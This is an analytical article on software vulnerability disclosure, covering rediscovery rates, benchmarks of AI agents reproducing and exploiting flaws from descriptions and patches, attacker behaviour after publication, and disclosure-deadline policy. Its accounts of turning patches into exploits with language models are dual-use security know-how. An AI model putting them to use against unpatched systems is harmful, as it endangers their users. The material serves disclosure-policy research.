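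Severity may matter as well. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues its duplicate rates by severity. Bug hunters rediscovered 16.9% of the most serious flaws, compared with 28.1% in the next tier and 25.8% in the one below. But in 2026 Project Zero argued that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Bugcrowd's figures are weak evidence against this because they include only people who reported what they found. The most serious flaws fetch the highest prices elsewhere, so some of their finders may have sold them instead.

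That problem affects all three studies. A criminal who finds a flaw does not report it, and once a patch is out, even an honest finder has little reason to. The rates therefore probably underestimate how often anyone finds the same flaw. But they could overestimate how often a hostile person does, because most of the people counted were honest.

A low rate also has two possible explanations, according to Ablon and Bogart. Flaws may be very hard to find, or they may be so plentiful that searchers seldom find the same one. Keeping a flaw secret is fairly safe in either case, but if flaws are plentiful, fixing one protects users less because an attacker could find another.

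### What AI tools have changed

All of these figures come from before people could ask an AI model to search a program for flaws. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to *Expanding Transparency*, its 2026 bug bounty announcement. The average report is also three times as long, because people use AI agents to write the reports as well as to find the flaws.

The announcement gives no totals, so the fifteenfold rise in duplicates doesn't show how much more likely a given flaw is to have a second finder, if at all. Suppose Google received 1,000 reports in 2023, of which 100 were duplicates (these numbers are invented). If it now receives 15,000 reports about 15 times as many flaws, the 1,500 duplicates are still 10%, and a given flaw is no more likely to be rediscovered than before. If it receives 5,000 reports, the share has tripled to 30%.

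Duplicates also grow faster than reports when more people search the same products, because each new report can match any earlier one. If there are far more flaws than reports, four times as many reports produce about 16 times as many duplicates, so a reported flaw is about four times as likely to have a second finder. This increase would come from the number of people searching, even if AI had not made them more likely to pick the same flaws.

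VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improved, and that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic has sent thousands of reports to developers, so it is in a good position to notice when someone else has already found the same bug. But ITPro quotes no figure for the rate, and Anthropic made the claim while explaining why it would cut its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. Project Zero is also shortening its deadlines, and gave the risk of several parties finding the same bug as one of its reasons.

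The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a critical flaw in April that let anyone complete a purchase from an online store for zero dollars. The vendor told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member who sorted the reports said that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, waves of nearly identical reports arrive within days.

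Eleven reports in six weeks is a lot, but it was possible before AI tools. One flaw in Herr and colleagues' data had 11 duplicates, or 12 reports in total. A shop accepting a price of zero is probably an unusually easy flaw to find, and people are more likely to talk about a flaw with 11 finders than about the many with only one. The case shows that many people can find the same easy flaw, but not how often that happens.

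### Eleven people with one model

The people who sent the waves of identical reports may not have been working independently. In 2005, Ozment listed shared tools among the causes of rediscovery, along with newly discovered types of flaw that everybody then looks for. In a later paper, *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment criticised existing search models for assuming that discoveries are independent. The simple model of the Porter search makes the same assumption.

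Suppose 100 attackers examine Porter with AI tools and each has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. If their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it. If they instead all use the same model and it gives everyone the same answer, there is a 1% chance that all 100 find the flaw and a 99% chance that nobody does. The average number of finders is one in both cases. If every finder reported the flaw, there would be an average of 0.37 duplicate reports in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Porter's users are far safer in the second case, so more duplicates can accompany less danger.

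They are safer only until somebody uses that model to find the flaw. A researcher who does so should expect every attacker who runs the same search to find it too. In practice, a model's answers vary from one run to the next and people ask it different questions, so the chance of rediscovery lies between the two cases. If Anthropic is right that different models increasingly find the same bugs, switching to another model gives little protection.

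The researcher can therefore judge her own case better from how she found the flaw than from an average rate. If she gave a public model Porter's code and an ordinary request, she should assume that others will soon find the flaw too, and that her silence protects users only briefly. If she needed an unusual idea or months of work, the old rates may still be a reasonable guide, and a post revealing that the flaw exists could do much more harm.

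Anand asks how many people find a flaw and stay quiet if ten honest researchers have reported it. Any estimate depends on a guess about what share of finders report what they find. If 90% do, 11 reports suggest about one silent finder. If half do, the same 11 reports suggest 11 silent finders, and if only a fifth do, 44. The share surely differs from flaw to flaw. Anyone could profit from the online store's mistake by ordering goods for nothing, but fewer people are tempted to keep quiet about a flaw that needs weeks of further work before it is worth money.

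## How much does a hint, a description or a patch speed up the work?

Rediscovery rates mix the effect of information with the effects of time, skill and the number of people searching. A cleaner test gives the same searcher the same flaw several times, with more information each time. People can't take such a test because they remember what they learned in earlier rounds. An AI agent (a language model that can read files, run commands and react to the results) can start each round without that memory. Researchers built these tests to measure how dangerous agents are, but the results also show how much each kind of disclosure helps.

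### From the code alone to the patch

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, an agent gets the unfixed program, typically about 390,000 lines of code. It has to produce a proof of concept, here an input that crashes the unfixed version but not the fixed one. In one experiment, the team varied the information given to an agent running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

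| What the agent received | Flaws reproduced | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The code alone | 3.5% | – |
| The code and a description | 9.4% | 2.7 times as many |
| All of that and a crash trace | 13.1% | 1.4 times as many |
| All of that, the patch and the repaired code | 17.1% | 1.3 times as many |

The descriptions have a median length of 24 words, but they usually give the rough location of the flaw, its type and its cause. In one case the description named the faulty function, and the agent found it with a simple text search. A crash trace lists the functions that were running when the program failed, with file names and line numbers. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) avoids the two highest levels because they leak parts of the solution. Those levels are useful for studying disclosure for the same reason.

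Information about some of these flaws might have been in GPT-4.1's training data. Of the 142 flaws disclosed after that data ended, it reproduced five from the code alone and eight with a description. That is a 1.6-fold gain instead of 2.7-fold, although with so few successes the difference could easily be chance.

The test probably understates the value of a patch. The agent that received the patch already had the crash trace, which showed where to look. A real attacker usually has the patch and a short advisory but no trace, so the patch would give him much of the information that the agent got from the trace.

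The test also can't measure the effect of announcing only that a vulnerability exists. Even the agent given nothing but code was told to demonstrate a vulnerability in a particular program, so it already knew that one existed and which product had it. The test also counted it as a failure if the agent found a different flaw from the chosen one, although that flaw might have been just as useful to an attacker.

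### Finding the flaw and using it

Even with the patch, the agent failed 83% of the time. The median patch in the collection changes seven lines in one file, which reduces the code to examine by a factor of about 55,000. Yet the agent succeeded only five times as often with the full set of information. Much of the difficulty was in building an input that reaches the faulty code and triggers the mistake. Given a description, GPT-4.1 succeeded 43.5% of the time when an input of fewer than 10 bytes was enough, but only about 6% of the time when the known input was longer than 100 bytes.

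A hint about a flaw's location shortens the search for it, but not the time needed to build an exploit. Suppose that finding the Porter flaw takes 20 weeks and turning it into an exploit takes one. Someone who learns the location finishes in one week instead of 21, which is 21 times as fast. If the exploit instead takes 20 weeks to build, the same hint reduces the total from 40 weeks to 20, which is only twice as fast.

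The same split appears in an older experiment. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 15 published flaws. With the public description, it exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). It never identified ten of the others, and it correctly identified the remaining four but failed to exploit them.

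The experiment's best-known result, the gap between 87% success with a description and 7% without one, rests on 15 flaws. The 7% is one success in 15, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. The agent could also search the web, so a description may have led it to explanations that other people had published. Nine other language models, including GPT-3.5, failed on every flaw even with the description, so the hint did not help models that lacked the skill to use it.

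In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 40 critical flaws in web applications and three agents running on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They report a best success rate of 13% without a description and 25% with one in their results section. But in their introduction they write that the best agent reached 13% with a description, so the size of the gain is unclear. Two of the three agents generally did better with descriptions.

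The third, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll program, for example, the published flaw was in an inner page, but AutoGPT got in through the login form. A description can therefore distract an attacker who only wants some way into a program. Such an attacker also gains less from the disclosure of one flaw than CyberGym's figures suggest, because he has other flaws to choose from.

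### What newer models have changed

Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Agents have since improved at both. In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave agents the current code of 431 projects and no hints, and the agents found 25 flaws that nobody had reported. In November 2026, Silvanovich wrote that Project Zero was finding several vulnerabilities a week in products where it had once found a few a year. The thousands of findings in Anthropic's ledger also began with models searching code for unknown flaws.

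Agents' success with a description has risen even more visibly. When CyberGym came out, the best agents reproduced about 20% of its flaws from a description. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1%, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst, which considers this version of the test saturated. Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the test, such as descriptions that don't match the patch, so the difference between 90% and 95% may mean little.

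These scores don't show whether descriptions have become more or less valuable, because companies mostly publish results only for the version with a description. A model that reproduces 90% of the flaws with a description might reproduce 80% without one, or only 10%, and the description would matter far more in the second case. The scores also don't measure speed. An agent that takes ten minutes gets the same score as one that takes five hours if both finish within the limit, although the difference could decide whether users install the patch in time.

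depthfirst recommends moving to tests such as *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which contains 920 flaws and requires agents to find each flaw, prove it and repair it. For measuring disclosure, the most useful experiment would run a current model on the same flaws with and without a description and record how long it took.

### Eight models look at one function

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described some of the flaws it had found. Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which has its own system for finding flaws, then tested how much of this work cheaper models could do. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort explains that he extracted the function containing each flaw, added some context, and asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess it.

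When shown the relevant code, all eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The cheapest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder because it required careful reasoning about how very large numbers behave. Even when shown the right code, only one model worked out the whole problem, and another described the code as robust.

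A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw when he showed it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran seven of the models on both versions, most of them three times. They flagged the faulty version in all 20 runs but also flagged the repaired version in 13 of 19, and only one model was right every time.

Because of those false alarms, most of the help comes from being pointed to the right function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 68% of sound functions, the rate in Fort's runs (13 of 19), would produce about 6,800 warnings, only one of them real. The repaired FreeBSD function was probably unusually easy to mistake for a flawed one, so the rate on ordinary code should be lower. But even a 1% rate would leave about 100 false warnings to check. Someone who already knows which function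 to examine has only one warning to check, and it is probably correct.

Reading all the code now costs little. The cheapest model in Fort's test could read a typical CyberGym program for about 43 cents, assuming ten tokens a line. Without a hint, a searcher spends mainly on separating the real flaw from false alarms, by running tests, using a better model or asking an expert. A hint about the flaw's location saves most of that cost.

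Fort's test therefore shows much about what people can do after a disclosure but little about whether these models would have found the flaws unaided. Fort acknowledges this, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search and noting that some prompts contained hints about the kind of mistake to consider. A critic in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objected to testing on isolated code with hints for the same reason.

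Fort replies in his article that a well-designed system creates the same situation without outside help, because it goes through a program piece by piece and shows each piece to a model. That fairly describes how such systems work, and AISLE credits its own with more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. But AISLE's system combines several models with filters and experts, so its record doesn't show how many false alarms the eight models would have raised on the rest of FreeBSD. The usefulness of unaided search with cheap models depends on that number.

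### What a patch gives away

Anyone with the old and new versions of Porter can compare them, discard the changes that only affect menus or help texts, and study the rest. One remaining change is a new check on file names. The old version evidently accepted the names this check rejects, so a reader can infer what went wrong and what sort of archive would trigger it. Patches often reveal how to attack the old version of a program, because they show which input it should have refused.

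With open-source software, anyone can compare the source code before and after a patch. Companies such as Microsoft usually ship only machine code, so an analyst first has to work out which parts of the two versions correspond. Small changes in the source can also rearrange a lot of machine code. Comparing machine code takes more skill, but specialists have done it for decades and have tools for much of the work.

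A deliberately broad patch, like the one Kaminsky's group chose, can reveal less about the flaw it fixes. An incomplete patch can reveal more than its writers intended, because it points attackers to a flaw that remains even for users who install the patch. Wang and colleagues' agents found at least 17 old patches that were incomplete. Developers needed three separate changes to repair one of these flaws, in a program for reading map data, and an agent could still crash the program after the first change.

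### Half an hour from patch to exploit

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues described a method that compared a program's old and new versions and automatically produced exploits for five Microsoft programs. They warned that it might not work in every case. They argued that defenders should plan for capable attackers, and that sending out updates in stages let the first recipients attack everyone still waiting. Others could check their experiment, but five successes don't show what share of all patches the method could handle.

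Language models let far more people do such work. According to The Decoder, Himanshu Anand, the Cloudflare analyst who was the eleventh person to report the online store's flaw, downloaded the changes from several React security patches and used a language model to build a working exploit. This took him 30 minutes, and he says it used to take experienced specialists days.

This is an anecdote about one person and one product. Anand has worked in security for more than ten years, he chose the example to argue that the usual deadlines no longer work, and he didn't time anyone doing the same job without a model. Other figures suggest a baseline of hours rather than days. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Zhu and colleagues spent between 5 and 24 hours on each of their flaws, including the time to set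 up the program. Half an hour would be 10 to 48 times faster, but the flaws and tasks differ too much for this to be more than a rough indication.

Project Zero goes further than Anand and assumes no delay. It gives no measurements, so this is best read as a working assumption by people who see many patches and exploits. Based on this assumption, Project Zero has stopped giving users 30 days to install a fix before it publishes the details. Silvanovich argues that those days gave a false sense of secrecy, because the patch had already revealed the flaw.

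None of this evidence gives the typical time from patch to exploit. CyberGym measures success within a limited number of steps, on flaws that Google's automated testing found in C and C++ programs. Those flaws may be easier or harder to reconstruct than those people find by reading code. Anand's half hour shows that an exploit can follow a patch quickly, but not how often it does.

How much the exact delay matters depends on how soon the user installs the patch. Suppose the hospital installs Porter 4.2 eight hours after its release. If attackers need a week to turn the patch into an exploit, the hospital is never exposed to that exploit, but if they need half an hour, it is exposed for seven and a half hours. The law firm that waits until August is exposed for more than two months in either case.

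## What do attackers and researchers do once the details are public?

The law firm that leaves Porter unpatched until August is harmed only if somebody attacks it. Researchers have used decoy computers, antivirus records and alarms from company networks to measure how attackers respond to publication. They counted attempted attacks and malicious files rather than losses.

### Fourteen decoys

A honeypot is a computer with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is probably malicious. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used traffic recorded from 14 honeypots running Windows, Linux, Solaris and OpenBSD. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and searched nine weeks of traffic, spread over late 2002 and 2003, for patterns typical of an attack on each one. The recordings also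 let them look for attacks on a flaw while it was still secret.

They estimated how the number of attacks per machine per day changed when a flaw's status changed:

| Change | Before-and-after comparison | Regression with controls for time and place |
|---|---|---|
| Secret flaw published without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Patch released for a flaw already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Secret flaw published together with a patch | +0.25 | +0.28 |

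The two methods give opposite results on whether a patch for a known flaw reduces or increases attacks. A third analysis, which accounted for the age of each flaw, gave the same result as the first. In all three, secret flaws attract the fewest attacks. The first two also give nearly the same figure for a flaw published with its patch, about one extra attack per machine every four days.

On average, the first attack came 16 days after a vulnerability was published with a patch, and 40 days after one was published without a patch. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers learn from patches. That fits the evidence on what patches reveal, but vendors may also have been quickest to patch the flaws that attackers most wanted to exploit.

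Attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws during those nine weeks, so all of these estimates depend heavily on a few popular ones. Honeypots also miss attackers who are after a specific target, such as one hospital, because they have no reason to visit a decoy.

### From a handful of victims to thousands

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) found the 18 zero-days mentioned earlier using data from 11 million real computers. Bilge and Dumitraş started with publicly known flaws, looked up the malicious files that the antivirus company Symantec had linked to each, and searched a log of downloads for the first appearance of those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw's disclosure, someone had been using a zero-day. Nobody had previously identified 11 of the 18 as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months.

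After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. The factors are so large partly because most of the zero-day attacks had hit very few machines. For example, if an attacker had used a flaw against three companies and criminals then tried it on 300,000 home computers, the factor would be 100,000.

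The true increase was probably smaller. Antivirus companies usually write their detection rules after a flaw becomes public, and the search of the download log could find an earlier attack only if it used exactly the same file. The search would therefore have missed attackers who altered the file for each victim before disclosure. Causation can also run the other way, because a rise in attacks can get a flaw noticed and disclosed.

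Even so, it would take a great many missed attacks to explain a factor in the thousands. Disclosure helped the victims of the original attacks, because it ended months in which no antivirus program could have warned them, but it put everyone else who hadn't patched at new risk.

### Sooner, wider and over earlier

Those two studies compare flaws before and after they became public. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full disclosure with coordinated disclosure, which they call limited disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article in LSE Business Review.

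They gave the sizes of most effects only in an earlier version, printed in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013, edited by Schneier). It covers 1,201 flaws and the years 2006 and 2007. Attacks on a flaw typically spread slowly at first, then fast, then level off, so they fitted the number of firms attacked by day t to the curve

N(t) = P / (1 + exp(−(Rt − D))).

P is the number of firms that attackers eventually reach, R is the speed of the spread, and D is the delay. Attackers have reached half of the P firms at time t = D/R. With full disclosure, attacks spread about 12 days earlier and eventually reached slightly more firms.

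A firm's risk of a first attack on any given day was also higher. Ransbotham and Mitra put the increase at 49.7%, but they seem to have taken that figure directly from a coefficient of 0.497. In the kind of model they used, the coefficient is a logarithm, so the increase is e^0.497 − 1, or about 64%. Part of the increase comes from how they measured time. They counted from when the finder reported the flaw to an agency or published it, and attackers hear later about a flaw that an agency is keeping private.

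The total number of attacks hardly differed with full disclosure, because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. It was 3.6% lower in the earlier version of the paper and about the same in the final one. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that defenders put up protection faster and attackers moved on. That is plausible, but they observed only the attacks, and attackers may have moved on because the next flaw was newer. They also found that full disclosure affected attacks more when many other flaws came out, perhaps because defenders were too busy.

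Both groups of flaws eventually became public, so the comparison measures the effect of giving the vendor a head start. The unchanged total therefore doesn't show that publication is harmless. The 960 firms also paid a security company for protection, and Ransbotham and Mitra warned that people without it might fare worse because attackers would turn to them instead.

Dangerous flaws complicate all of these comparisons because they attract both journalists and criminals. Criminals would want a flaw that gives complete control of a popular server even if the press ignored it. To deal with this, Arora and colleagues compared each flaw with itself at different times, and Mitra and Ransbotham adjusted for the type of flaw, the difficulty of exploiting it and the damage it could do. Neither team could adjust for everything that makes a flaw attractive to criminals, such as how many rich companies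 run the product.

### Minus seven days

The best-known measure of attackers' speed is the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation, published by Google's Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and had fallen to five days by 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the latest figure at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch was released.

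A few very early attacks can make the average negative even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploited two flaws 60 and 3 days before their patches, and three others 1, 7 and 20 days after, the average would be −7 days but the median would be one day after the patch.

Mandiant's figure is therefore a poor measure of how fast people turn patches into exploits. Attackers exploit zero-days before a patch exists, so a larger share of zero-days lowers the average even when the people who work from patches are no faster than before. Attackers can also exploit the same flaw both before and after the patch. Help Net Security describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited as a zero-day, and three more groups began exploiting it after Microsoft had shipped the patches.

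The figure also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploits, because Mandiant drew its 2025 data from its own investigations of targeted attacks. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the share of disclosures with confirmed exploitation at 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. At the 2025 rate, −7 days would be the wrong forecast for roughly 992 of the next thousand advisories. The choice of average also makes a large difference. In Rapid7's data, exploited flaws took a median of 5 days to reach CISA's list of flaws under attack, but a mean of 28.5, because a few slow ones pulled the mean up.

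### The flaws next door

React was not the only product in which a famous disclosure led to further flaws:

| First flaw | Published | Related flaws that followed | Time until the last of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellshock, in the command program bash | 24 September 2014 | 5 | About a week |
| Log4Shell, in the logging component Log4j | 9 December 2021 | 3 | 19 days |
| Spectre and Meltdown, in processors | 3 January 2018 | 2 by 21 May 2018, and many since | 138 days for the first two |

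Shellshock, a flaw in the program bash, is the clearest case of a disclosure leading researchers to related flaws. Bash runs commands on most Linux computers, and an attacker could hide commands in text that it read as it started up. On the day of the announcement, Tavis Ormandy of Google showed that the first fix was incomplete. Researchers then found four more mistakes in the code that reads such text. That code was about 25 years old, and nobody had publicly reported any of these flaws before. The five found after Shellshock all became public within a week of the announcement, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Florian Weimer of Red Hat limited the damage with a patch that stopped bash from running that code on ordinary text, so it also blocked flaws that nobody had found yet.

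With Log4Shell, the first follow-up vulnerability again came from an incomplete fix, which failed in some configurations. Of the other two, both milder, one let attackers crash a program and the other was useful only to someone who could already change Log4j's settings. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found traces of the original attack from 1 December, more than a week before the details were published, but saw mass exploitation only after publication.

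The Spectre family is weaker evidence that disclosure prompts new work than its size suggests, because some of the later discoveries didn't depend on the January 2018 announcement. Jann Horn of Project Zero, who found one of the two variants published that May, was among the discoverers of the original flaws and already knew about them. In August, two teams published Foreshadow, another attack on Intel's processors. The first team had reported it to Intel on 3 January, the day Spectre and Meltdown became public, and must have found it before reading the details. The second team reported it 20 days later. The announcement did prompt research by others, and groups with no part in the original discovery have since found further variants, such as Retbleed in 2022.

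Attackers return to old flaws too. In June 2022 Project Zero reviewed the 18 zero-days that attackers were known to have used so far that year, and judged at least nine to be variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Over the whole year, Google counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41%. Often the vendor had blocked the first exploit's route but left the underlying mistake in place. The counts don't cover how attackers found the variants. Some probably studied the patch, while others may have known about both flaws from the start and switched to the second when the first was patched. The 41% is a share of detected zero-days, so it doesn't measure how often published flaws lead to another attack.

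### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

In the spring of 2026, three such discoveries occurred within about two weeks in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine.

Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori reported the first, Copy Fail, on 23 March. Theori says its AI tool, Xint Code, found the flaw in about an hour of scanning. Developers added a fix to the public source code on 1 April, and Theori published the details on 29 April. Some major distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that people install) had not yet shipped an update by then, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. The Decoder reported that the exploit was a 732-byte script that worked on nearly every distribution going back to 2017. CISA added Copy Fail to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May, two days after publication,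 according to Borecraft's page on Copy Fail (2026).

On 30 April, one day after Theori's announcement, the independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes it as two flaws that an attacker uses in sequence. The embargo was due to end on 12 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, but it ended early, on 7 May, when somebody else published an exploit. Kim consulted the Linux maintainers and, at their request, released his own explanation and exploit the same day, before the distributions had patches ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder.

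Press accounts differ on how the embargo failed. The Decoder wrote that third parties had independently discovered the same kind of flaw. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* quotes Kim as saying that "an unrelated third party independently published the exploit", and adds that nobody knew who it was. Kim's statement is about the publication, though, and doesn't explain how the third party found the flaw.

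A developer who calls himself SiCk answered the question for his own exploit that evening. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list, he gave this order of events:

1. The maintainer Steffen Klassert's fix for one of the two flaws appeared in a public source tree.
2. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, said publicly that the fix concerned a flaw of the same class as Copy Fail.
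3. SiCk read the fix, recognised the mistake behind it and built an exploit.
4. He published it on 7 May, crediting Kim, Klassert, Spengler and the finders of Copy Fail.

He wrote that he had not been in contact with anyone under the embargo and had not known it ran until 12 May. So the one person known to have broken the embargo worked from a public patch, not from a leak or his own rediscovery of the flaw. Copy Fail helped indirectly, because people had learned from it what this kind of mistake looks like. They also knew from Spengler's remark which of the kernel's many changes to read.

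This is SiCk's own account, but the dates support it. The fix is from 5 May, which leaves two days to read it and write an exploit. He referred only to "at least one" of the exploits in circulation, so someone else may have developed another in a different way.

It is harder to say whether Kim himself started from Copy Fail. One day is very little time to find and report two kernel flaws, but the fix for Copy Fail had been public since 1 April. According to The Record, Theori's own scan had found more flaws in the same area before the company published anything. At least some of the neighbouring flaws were therefore found through the original search, not because of the publicity.

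The third discovery, Fragnesia, came out on 13 May. In a mailing-list exchange that Jan Schaumann quotes, Kim wrote that the fix of 5 May had accidentally created the hole, which had therefore existed for only about nine days. Fragnesia's finders had described a wider range of versions as vulnerable. If Kim is right, Fragnesia is a different kind of follow-on, because the repair created it. Bilge and Dumitras cite an estimate that more than 10% of security patches contain mistakes of their own.

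### What Heartbleed bought

The search that follows a disclosure can also bring help. When Heartbleed became public on 7 April 2014, the OpenSSL project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Most of its income came from consulting work.

Attackers began exploiting the flaw within a day. They stole the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from the Canada Revenue Agency before it shut down its website. Funding also came quickly. On 24 April, 17 days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation announced a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, had each promised it $100,000 a year for three years. In May the fund agreed to pay two full-time OpenSSL developers and support an independent audit of the code. Other programmers left OpenSSL and started their own trimmed-down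 versions, LibreSSL and Google's BoringSSL.

People also began to read the code. On 5 June OpenSSL's developers fixed a flaw that had been there for about 16 years and let an eavesdropper in the right position decrypt traffic. They fixed several times as many flaws in 2015 as in 2013, mostly because they were fixing flaws that had been in the code for years.

About three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether direct warnings lead operators to patch. They found the operators of servers that were still vulnerable and emailed a randomly chosen half of them first. Within about a week, 39.5% of that half had patched, compared with 26.8% of the others, so the emails led some operators to patch even after weeks of worldwide news coverage.

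The funding that followed Heartbleed mostly went to projects people already worried about. Log4j was in at least as many products as OpenSSL, but volunteers were still maintaining it largely in their spare time when Log4Shell became public in 2021, more than seven years after Heartbleed.

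## How long should the details stay private?

The Porter researcher agreed to keep the details private until 20 May, and the vendor had its fix ready by then. If the vendor had asked for another six months, she would have had to choose between publishing a flaw that had no patch and leaving users exposed to anyone else who found it. Researchers have argued about this choice since the 1990s. Project Zero and Anthropic changed their disclosure rules three days apart in November 2026.

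### Three answers

People who favour publishing at once usually argue that attackers may already be using the flaw, so users need the warning and the vendor needs a reason to hurry. Faster fixes also leave attackers fewer open flaws at any one time, according to the summary of this argument in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010).

Some people who maintain open-source projects also want immediate publication because keeping an embargo is extra work, and many of them are unpaid. Nick Wellnhofer, the only maintainer of libxml2, a library that Apple, Google and Microsoft use to read structured data, stopped accepting embargoed reports in 2025. He said coordinated disclosure mostly benefits large technology companies, according to OSnews' *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports, citing unsustainable burden*. The developers of the Linux kernel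 immediately publish any report that looks AI-generated, because attackers can probably find whatever an AI tool can, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026).

The best argument for letting the vendor choose the date is that only the vendor knows how hard the repair is. On 11 August 2026, researchers using an OpenAI model found a way to exploit a flaw in PHP, the language behind most websites. The repair required major changes to PHP's core, and the patched versions came out 71 days later, on 21 October, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports. A 30-day deadline from 11 August would have made the details public on 10 September, 41 days before anyone could install a fix. But the security company Wiz independently found at least one of the two flaws involved, and information leaked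 on 20 October, so the developers released the patches a day early.

Someone who reports a flaw privately with a fixed deadline gives the vendor a set amount of time to act before the details are published. Supporters of deadlines accept that some flaws will be published before they are fixed, because they expect vendors to take the threat of publication seriously and fix the rest sooner.

### From Bugtraq to 90 days

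Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993, when many researchers believed that vendors ignored private reports. Subscribers posted full details of flaws, often with working exploits. CERT/CC usually waited for vendors to produce a fix before publishing anything, and critics on the list thought it waited far too long. In October 2000, it adopted a default policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, though it could publish sooner or later in exceptional cases.

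Many vendors still expected researchers to wait for a fix, however long it took. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published details of a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, saying that Microsoft would not commit to a fix within 60 days. Attacks followed within days, and Microsoft released a patch in July, well within 60 days of the report. Vendors could cite the case as a reason to wait, since publication had exposed users to attack, but researchers could also cite it as evidence that publication speeds up fixes.

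A week after that patch, Evans, Ormandy and five colleagues at Google published their case against waiting indefinitely. They wrote that vendors were using the word "responsible" to put off fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers with the same tools rediscovered the flaws. They proposed at most 60 days for a critical flaw in widely used software. If a vendor missed the deadline, the researcher would publish an analysis and any workaround. They later added that the limit wasn't meant as a punishment. They thought that after 60 days users were better off knowing enough to disable a service or restrict access to it.

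Google founded Project Zero in 2014 with a 90-day deadline for vendors to fix a flaw. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's monthly patches were due, and Microsoft objected publicly. Project Zero then introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that had nearly finished a fix. In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 even when the fix had come much earlier. In 2021 it switched to the 90+30 rule, which gave users another 30 days to install the patch if the vendor had met the deadline. Project Zero expected to shorten both periods in later years, but they stayed the same until November 2026.

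### Why a vendor left alone is slow

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008) modeled the choice of a deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A planner acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, announces that it will publish the flaw after T days. The vendor then decides on which day, τ, to release a patch. A faster patch costs more, so the vendor's cost C(τ) falls as τ rises. Customers' losses L(τ, T) grow for as long as there is no patch, and they grow faster once the flaw is public. The vendor feels only a share λ of those losses, for instance through lost sales, so it minimises

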